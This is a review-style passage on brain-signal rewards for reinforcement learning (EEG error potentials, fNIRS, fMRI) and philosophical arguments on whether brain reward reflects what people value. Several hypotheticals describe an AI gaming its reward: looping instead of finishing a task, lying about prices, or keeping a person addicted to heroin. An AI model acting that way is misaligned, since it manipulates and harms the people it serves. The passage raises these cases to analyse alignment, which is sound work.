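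Learning suffers more when the decoder misses errors much more often than it raises false alarms. In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2017), seven people directed a real robot arm with hand gestures of their own choosing, and the robot had to learn which gesture meant which action. Its only reward was 1 when the decoder found no error and 0 when it found one. The decoder's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on wrong and on correct actions, was 90 percent, and the robot chose the right action in 92 percent of its 60 attempts. The researchers had already trained the robot on a few examples of each gesture with perfect simulated feedback. In a simulated version, the robot made an average of 9.6 mistakes in 90 actions, with significantly fewer in the second half.

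For two of the seven people, the decoder missed about half of the real robot's errors, and the robot made the most mistakes with these two. A missed error gives the robot the full reward for a wrong action, while a false alarm only withholds the reward for a correct one. The researchers had tried to prevent missed errors by giving a reward only if the decoder found no error in either of two overlapping stretches of EEG.

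Missed errors could do more harm in a task with many steps. For one participant, the decoder missed 50 percent of errors and raised false alarms on 4 percent of correct actions. If the reward is −1 when the decoder detects an error and +1 otherwise, correct moves earn 0.92 on average and wrong moves earn 0. Suppose a device is two steps from its target, the task ends when it arrives, and the discount factor is 0.9. Going straight there earns 0.92 + 0.9 × 0.92 = 1.75. Stepping forward and back forever earns 0.92/(1 − 0.81) = 4.84, so a device that maximizes reward would never arrive. With the discount factor of 0.4 that Iturrate and colleagues used, going straight to the target would earn more.

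### Brain signals alongside an ordinary reward

Both of these systems use the decoded signal as the reward itself. Many others add it to a reward that the task already supplies, as Donoso proposes for language models. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, trained a simulated robot arm to move an object past obstacles. At each step the arm received

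r = r_task + α(0.5 − p)

where r_task covers success and collisions, p is the decoded probability that an observer saw an error, and α is the weight of the brain signal. Without the brain signal, the arm succeeded in 22 percent of attempts. With α at 0.3 it succeeded in 37 percent, and with α at 0.5 in only 14 percent, although it also had fewer collisions. Results varied widely within each setting, so the best weight is uncertain, but the drop at 0.5 suggests that a noisy brain signal can drown out a correct task reward. The EEG came from a public dataset of people watching other robot actions, so nobody was judging this arm.

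In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) collected human judgements only before training began. Five people watched up to 20 sample games in which an agent moved through a maze, and their reactions, decoded from EEG, became an extra reward. The agent then learned about 2.25 times as fast as one rewarded only for winning. The method needed about 500 labelled moves per person, compared with about 2,070 when someone watched the entire training. The weight of the extra reward shrank from 3 at the start to about 0.25 after 200 games, so the agent's later behaviour depended mostly on the game's own reward.

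*Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals* (Akinola, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used errors decoded from brain signals to train a rough policy that guided the robot's early exploration. The robot then learned from the task reward rather than from the brain signal, so a bad decoder would waste time but would not change the goal.

### What a judgement of error reveals about reward

Someone who sees a robot step towards its target approves before anything good has happened. The error-related potential therefore reflects a comparison between the values of actions, which already takes the future into account. Xu and colleagues' method shows what this leaves undetermined. They assumed that people judge moves according to the usual noisy model of choice, and found the action values Q that best fitted the decoded judgements. They then calculated the extra reward as

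r(s, a) = Q(s, a) + t(s) − γ max[Q(s′, a′) + t(s′)]

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. The judgements say nothing about t, which can be any function of the state. It plays the same part as ν in the formula for the rewards that fit a person's choices, and Xu and colleagues chose the t that kept the rewards small. Under this model, error-related potentials leave the same ambiguity as behaviour. If a robot guide led the woman past the bakery, she would notice a mistake whether she wanted the pastry or the company.

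Error-related potentials can still be evidence of which goal on a short list a person wants. In *Shared Control of a Robot Using EEG-Based Feedback Signals*, Iturrate, Omedes and Montesano (2013) used IRL to infer a person's intended target from decoded errors alone, and their robot found the target in a grid world. Suppose the target is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom, and the decoder is right 73.5 percent of the time. If the robot moves up and the decoder reports an error, the odds that the target is at the bottom rise by a factor of 0.735/0.265 ≈ 2.8. Five such readings raise the odds by a factor of about 160.

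The inference works because the experimenters already know almost everything about the person's goal. They instructed the person to want the robot to reach one of a few positions, and they calibrated the decoder on moves they knew to be right or wrong. This shows whether a stronger signal means the person judges a move to be right or wrong, which the scans of the man choosing cake could not show by themselves, but it does not show that the volunteer cares whether a cursor reaches a red square.

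The strength of the signal is also hard to interpret. In the maze, the decoder correctly identified 77 percent of wrong moves into a new square but only 72 percent of the cases where the agent wrongly stayed put. If each detected error gave a reward of −1 and each missed error gave +1, the average rewards would be −0.54 and −0.44, so an agent would learn that standing still is the milder mistake. Xu and colleagues suggest that some errors matter more to the observer. Alternatively, a wrong movement may be easier to notice.

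### Brain signals compared with button presses

Xu and colleagues also asked online workers to label moves in a maze by pressing one key for correct and another for wrong. They excluded workers who responded to fewer than half of the moves.

| Method | Time between moves | Correct moves labelled correct | Wrong moves labelled wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 1.5 seconds | 74% | 53% |
| Button | 1.0 seconds | 70% | 53% |
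| Button | 0.5 seconds | 56% | 22% |
| EEG | 1.5 seconds | 70% | 73% |

EEG caught more of the wrong moves, but the comparison favours EEG because its volunteers were supervised in a laboratory, while the workers pressing keys were anonymous and may have been distracted. An attentive person with enough time would probably do far better with the keys. If that person were right 95 percent of the time, each key press would have a Bayes factor of 19, and matching it would take about three agreeing EEG readings. Key presses also require no electrodes or calibration, and people can explain in words what was wrong.

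A decoded signal makes more sense for someone who cannot press a button. Iturrate and colleagues note that researchers have decoded error-related potentials in patients with severe motor disabilities. Kim, Kirchner and colleagues give the example of a factory worker who is fitting a windscreen with a robot's help and notices the robot move clumsily, but has no time to comment. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, a 2026 review, found 13 relevant studies, all carried out in laboratories rather than factories.

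### Near-infrared signals

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines infrared light through the forehead to measure blood oxygen near the surface of the prefrontal cortex. It is much more portable than an fMRI scanner but has the same slow response. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) recorded fNIRS signals from 25 people as they watched or controlled a robot arm and two video games. When people watched, the agent performed well until a random moment and then badly for the rest of the attempt, which gave the slow signal time to change.

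The researchers trained decoders to distinguish good play from bad and measured them by the F1 score, which penalises both missed failures and false alarms. Guessing would score 0.50. Decoders scored between 0.61 and 0.72 on people whose data had been used in training, but only 0.44 to 0.54 on new people. Calibration with a fifth of a new person's data raised these scores to between 0.52 and 0.57. The scores for people in the training data may be too high. Each reading covered 5 to 7 seconds and a new one began every second or two, so neighbouring readings shared most of their data. If the researchers divided the readings at random, the training set would have contained near-copies of the test data.

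*An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* applied such decoders to the training of a simulated robot arm, using recordings from 21 people. Adding the decoded signal to the robot's estimates of action value clearly sped up learning, while adding it to the reward made little or no difference. The benefit shrank when the researchers deliberately corrupted the decoder's output. They suggest that changing the value estimates affects the robot's behavior most directly. Another possible reason is that a judgement about an action is already a judgement about its value, so it belongs in the value estimates rather than in the immediate reward.

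The researchers also used the signal to decide which moments the robot should replay most often during learning. In one condition, these moments came from people steering the arm by remote control, often badly. This is close to the third use, in which the scan helps decide how much each human action should count. But the decoder estimated how good the action was, not whether the person was hesitating or acting from habit. None of the other systems tests the third use.

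The labels for these decoders came from well-trained robot policies rather than from the people in the study. A move counted as good if it resembled what those policies would have done, so the researchers needed a solution to the task before they could build the decoder. If someone preferred a slower and gentler movement, the labels would have marked that preference as an error.

### Recordings from inside the skull

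Electrodes inside the brain can record the neurons that neuroscientists associate with value. *Using economic value signals from primate prefrontal cortex in neuro-engineering applications* describes a decoder that uses the activity of neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex to predict which of two options a monkey will choose. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when its prediction matched the monkey's choice and 0 otherwise, so the reward came from the monkey's behaviour and the brain activity was only the input. The electrodes picked up different neurons in each session, so the researchers had to train a new decoder every time.

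Work on rodents comes closer to using a brain signal as reward. According to Iturrate and colleagues, researchers have extracted information from the rodent nucleus accumbens and used it to adapt a brain-controlled device by reinforcement learning. Few people would accept brain surgery to train a robot, but patients who already have electrodes implanted for medical reasons might take part.

### Language models trained on moral judgement

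One group of researchers tried to improve the moral reasoning of language models with fMRI. They used existing scans of people who had read short stories about harmful, impure or neutral acts and rated each act from 1 to 4. They fine-tuned four models of the BERT family, which are small by current standards, to predict brain activity from the text of the stories. They then tested whether the models did better on a separate set of questions about common-sense morality.

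Adding the brain scans to the training did not consistently improve results over training on the moral questions alone. One model gained 2.5 percentage points on the standard test and 1 point on a harder version, both within the margin of error. Training on the scans also did not make the models' internal activity resemble the brain data more closely, so the models may have learned very little from them. In that case the experiment cannot show whether the scans contained anything useful about morality.

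The team spent much of its effort preparing the data. The raw scans had up to 200,000 voxels, included signals from eyes and skulls, and differed in size from person to person. After several attempts, the team switched to a version that another laboratory had reduced to 1,024 brain regions. They also had to choose which moment of each scan to use, and the last usable one worked best for three of the four models. They did not get to training on regions linked to moral judgement or testing whether the participants' own ratings would help.

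The models learned to predict activity across the whole brain, and nobody decoded value from it, so this was not a test of fMRI as a reward signal. Much of that activity reflects reading, so a model could have predicted the scans fairly well without learning which acts people condemned. The ratings measured people's moral judgments directly and cost almost nothing to collect.

### Rewards from fMRI

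Neither these systems nor the simulated-driving study uses value decoded from fMRI as a reward. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) likewise describes training on brain data as largely unexplored for high-level cognition.

*Towards generative AI based fMRI paradigms reinforcement* (Gallitto, 2025) is the closest case. It uses fMRI activity in the primary visual cortex as the reward. The agent chooses the contrast and flicker rate of an image and learns which combination produces the strongest response. This requires no assumption linking brain activity to value, because the goal is the response itself. If the reward came from the ventral striatum instead, the agent might learn to startle people, as a language model might under Donoso's formula.

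EEG may offer a cheaper substitute for the fMRI scanner. *From surface to depth*, a 2026 study, trained a neural network to estimate fMRI activity in the ventral striatum from EEG, so people might eventually need only a cap of electrodes. The network still transfers poorly from one person to another, and its output would be as ambiguous as the fMRI signal it estimates.

A small demonstration with fMRI looks feasible, though it would take much longer than asking people directly for their goal. Xu and colleagues needed about 500 labels per person for their maze task, using a decoder that was slightly over 70 percent accurate. An fMRI decoder that judged single moves with 62 percent accuracy would need roughly four times as many labels, or about 2,000, for the same precision. At one move every 12 seconds, collecting them would take each person nearly seven hours in the scanner.

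## Philosophical arguments: whether a brain reward signal is what a person values

If a scanner could perfectly measure the reward in a person's brain in every situation, an AI could choose whatever gave that person the most reward over a lifetime. We could not determine from the measurements alone whether it should, because that depends on what is good for people.

The best argument in favour is that the brain's response is automatic, so it does not depend on what people are willing to admit or able to put into words. Camerer, in *The case for mindful economics*, makes this point about pupils, which widen involuntarily when people find something difficult or exciting. Someone may call a task easy when their pupils suggest it is hard. Bernheim (2008), in *On the Potential of Neuroeconomics*, explains that people who rate their happiness from one to seven also have to decide what each number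 means. They may use four for whatever is normal at the time, so a woman who answers "four" before and after a promotion may still have become happier.

Although the brain's response is automatic, Bernheim replies that researchers interpret it as pleasure only because people choose the things that produce it or report pleasure while it occurs. A signal calibrated on easy cases could still help with hard ones. But if researchers calibrate it only on people's reports, the calibration gives them no reason to trust the signal over a person's report when the two later disagree.

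### Whether a life rich in reward is a good life

In *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021), the philosopher Patrick Butlin proposes that a set of values is a good target for AI only if a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it. He takes a reward function to be an innate disposition to treat certain things as good or bad for the purpose of learning. Food, sex and some social contact have positive reward, while injury and illness have negative reward. People have to learn to value ice cream, books and particular friends. The reward function is therefore more fundamental than their other values, which also depend on their circumstances.

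Reward does fairly well on this test at first. A life high in reward would include good meals, close relationships and little pain. Some researchers think that progress in learning is itself rewarding, in which case such a life would also include knowledge and achievement.

All this assumes that the reward comes from real friends and real learning. In standard reinforcement learning, the agent receives reward from outside, but an animal's brain has to generate its own reward signals from what the animal perceives. The "agent" of the theory therefore corresponds to only part of the animal's mind, and electrical stimulation could give that part a great deal of reward. Bernheim imagines a malevolent authority secretly attaching everyone to machines that reproduce the brain activity of a pleasant life, and bets that almost everyone would find this abhorrent. An AI that maximised measured reward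 would have a reason to build such machines. People who think only pleasure matters can accept this result, but Bernheim thinks well-being also includes autonomy, liberty and a firm grasp on reality.

Butlin also doubts that people have a single reward function. Many neuroscientists accept that the brain learns values through several systems, which may use different rewards. Suppose one system gives cake 4 and salad 1, while another gives cake 1 and salad 3. If the AI gives the first system a weight of w and the second a weight of 1 − w, it will prefer cake when

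4w + (1 − w) > w + 3(1 − w)

which means when w is more than 0.4. Even a perfect scanner would supply only the four rewards, not w. The AI could weight each system by its influence on the person's choices, but it would then repeat whatever compromise the person already makes, good or bad. Butlin adds that reinforcement learning may be a poor model of human valuation, in which case people may have no reward function to measure.

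### Wanting, liking and the price of wine

For Jeremy Bentham and many nineteenth-century economists, utility meant pleasure and the absence of pain, which is now called experienced utility. Modern economists usually infer utility from choices, and this is called decision utility. The two would match if people always chose what they would enjoy most. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, find problems with using either alone to guide public policy. People mispredict what will make them happy, so their choices are an unreliable guide to their happiness. But people knowingly give up some happiness for other things they value, such as a more meaningful life, and a measure of experienced utility would leave those things out.

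The neuroscientist Kent Berridge found a similar division in the brain, between wanting something and liking it. Some lesions and drugs made rats work harder for food without changing how much they seemed to enjoy eating it. Berridge judged their enjoyment from their facial expressions, which are an uncertain guide, but many people in the later stages of addiction also describe craving a drug irresistibly and getting no pleasure from it. A decoder trained on effort or purchases could therefore learn to detect wanting rather than liking, and an AI that maximised the decoder's output might keep supplying a drug that the person no longer enjoys.

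Measuring liking raises a different problem. In one experiment, people in a scanner sipped wine after researchers told them its price. When the stated price was high (up to $90 a bottle), the same wine produced a stronger response in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, and people said they liked it more. This weakens the argument from automatic responses, because the price affected the brain as well as the ratings. But people may have enjoyed the wine more, and the scanner may have measured their experience correctly. An AI that maximised this signal could then succeed by lying about prices. Most drinkers would object if they found out, but neither their brain response at the first sip nor their rating would reveal that objection.

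### Heroin

Heroin would produce a strong reward response in many people who have good reason never to try it. Suppose a woman refuses heroin because she has learned about addiction and evaluates the prospect of taking it as terrible. Her reward circuit would still respond to the drug far more than to a pastry. Her brain has learned to assign a low value to taking heroin, even though the reward signal that would train her brain if she took it would be high.

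Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens the habits of thought and action that led to it, but that the agent need not come to pursue reward itself. The woman has never had heroin, so its reward has never shaped her. A researcher who could study her reward circuit in isolation would learn that it responds to heroin but miss her reasons for refusing. *Two notions of a goal* agrees that agents do not usually learn to pursue reward as such, so on both accounts her reward function is not a list of her goals. But it argues that reward must also serve as a measure of success, because it would otherwise be hard to explain how people develop goals at all.

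A defender of brain reward could reply that the AI should count the harm that follows. Suppose heroin gives a reward of 100 once and addiction gives −20 at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total is 100 − 20 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = −80, so the AI would refuse the drug on her behalf. With a discount factor of 0.8, the total is +20, so the AI would accept it. The decision depends on the discount factor, which the reward readings do not contain. A capable AI might also prevent the harm by providing a steady supply and good medical care. Every reward would then be positive, and the AI would keep her on heroin for life. She might refuse even this, because she wants to go on caring about her children and her work.

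The AI could instead use her learned evaluation, measured while she considers the offer. This would give the right answer today. But the evaluation is a value, so using it as the reward at every step would bring back the errors caused by confusing value with reward. It would also change if she became addicted. An AI that maximized only how highly she valued her situation would have an incentive to get her addicted, since her new values would be easy to satisfy.

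*Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes that reward signals are not the mind's goal but evidence about a further quantity, "basic value", which the mind is trying to estimate and achieve. Similarly, light on the retina helps a person judge how far away a tree is, but the judgement is about the tree, not the retina. On this view, reward from a drug or an electrode is like an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know its cause. People can also revise the estimate using other information, as when someone wants a doughnut less after reading that it has 600 calories.

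If this is right, a decoded signal should be treated as evidence about what a person wants rather than as the reward label. It also has to be good evidence. De Font-Reaulx shows that ordinary learning from prediction errors still finds the right values if the signal is correct on average for each step, but can fail if the signal is systematically misleading, for example if basic value depends on healthy eating and the signal responds to sugar. The theory includes no method for finding basic value in a brain. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in motivation, so a man could pursue holiness as his basic value even if nothing in the world were holy.

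### Self-control, and impulses in behaviour

Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel scanned dieters in 2009 to study how self-control affects valuation. The dieters rated foods separately for taste and health, then chose what to eat. Activity in the vmPFC tracked the value their choices implied. It reflected both taste and health in dieters who often turned down tasty but unhealthy food, but only taste in the others. A region in the side of the prefrontal cortex was more active when people exercised self-control, and it appeared to influence the vmPFC.

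The vmPFC signal therefore reflected more than appetite, which gives some support to using it to measure considered preferences. But it followed the choices of both groups. If a man on a diet keeps choosing cake, his vmPFC signal is likely to be high for cake too, and an AI that maximised the signal would help him break his diet, even though his decision to diet is evidence that he wants to eat less cake.

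Behaviour has the same problem. Ordinary IRL would infer from the man's meals that he wants cake, and from an addict's purchases that the addict wants heroin, so these cases are no reason to prefer behaviour to brain data in general. Behaviour does have one advantage, because it includes choices about future choices. Bernheim describes a recovering alcoholic who drinks whenever he socialises with drinkers, but who at other times would gladly commit himself not to. The two choices conflict, and an algorithm has to assign a weight to each.

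Brain research can help with that decision. Bernheim and Rangel argue that the brain uses a prediction error signal to learn how much reward to expect from cues, such as the sight of a bar, and that addictive drugs stimulate this signal directly. The error therefore never shrinks to zero with experience, they say. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the drug always produces an error of at least 2. Each use then raises the forecast by at least 0.2, and fifty uses raise it by at least 10, however little the person enjoys the drug. When the alcoholic drinks among drinkers, his choice probably rests on an exaggerated forecast, so Bernheim gives more weight to the commitment.

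Here the brain evidence is used to improve the model of the planner, not to decode reward. The argument relies on general findings about addiction, so nobody has to scan the alcoholic.

### The dispute over mindless economics

Economists have argued about whether brain data can reveal preferences. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, hold that such data cannot confirm or refute an economic model, because the models describe choices, not the brain. They argue that a theory inspired by brain data adds something only if it predicts new choices, which economists can test by observing what people choose. They also regard brain-based measures of welfare as social activism, because proponents of these measures recommend changing people's preferences instead of taking them as given.

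Gul and Pesendorfer are right about some ambiguities in reward inference. A robot does not need to determine which of two reward functions is correct if they differ only by potential-based shaping. But the rational and anti-rational readings of the man who eats cake predict exactly the same choices, and they imply that a robot should do opposite things. That difference matters to a robot acting on the man's behalf, though an economist who only wants to forecast cake sales can ignore it.

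Noah Smith (2015), in *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on*, gives a similar example from finance. Share prices depend on both investors' attitudes to risk and their expectations, so we cannot tell from prices alone which caused a change. Surveys of expectations can help, and brain data might in principle do the same. But Smith could not think of much that neuroscience had contributed to economics by then.

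Camerer answers Gul and Pesendorfer with a prediction made from brain scans. In a study by Hsu and colleagues, people with a stronger dislike of gambles with unknown odds had more activity in part of the orbitofrontal cortex. The study extended this relationship to zero activity to predict how patients with damage there would treat such gambles. The predicted score was 0.85, and the patients' actual choices gave 0.82. The match is impressive, but it concerns one number for a group of patients, which describes how people handle uncertainty more than what they want. The result supports using brain data to model the planner.

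On welfare, Camerer compares the assumption that choices always reveal what people truly prefer to an ostrich sticking its head in the sand. But he would rather use a person's own choices than a brain measure to identify mistakes, a position close to Bernheim's.

Bernheim accepts brain data as evidence but would not let a brain measure overrule a settled choice. If someone chose A over B however the options were presented, and a neural index favoured B, Bernheim would conclude that the index had missed something important to the person. His reason is mathematical. Let well-being u depend on brain signals s and the situation E, and let reported happiness h depend on all three:

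u = V(s, E) and h = R(u, s, E)

A researcher can observe s and h but not V or R. Whatever well-being the researcher assumes in each situation, some V and R will fit all the observations. Armstrong and Mindermann's planner and reward function are underdetermined in the same way.

Bernheim sees two legitimate uses for brain data. One is to identify choices that people made without properly processing the facts, as with the alcoholic. The other is to predict choices that people never get to make, such as how much money they would give up to prevent an oil spill. In reward inference, the second use could fill gaps in the behavioural record, but the predictions would first have to become much more accurate.

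*Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, a later paper by Bernheim and co-authors, uses a person's choices to work out how much each mental state matters to them. If a woman can keep some money and feel guilty, or give it away and feel proud, her preferences among such combinations show how much guilt matters to her. Decoded brain signals could in principle replace her reports of these feelings, and her choices would supply the weights that a scanner cannot measure, like w in the example of cake and salad. This assumes that she can trade guilt against money consistently. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions such assumptions, because some human values may not be comparable on a single scale. If so, no set of weights could combine them into one reward function, even if each were measured perfectly.
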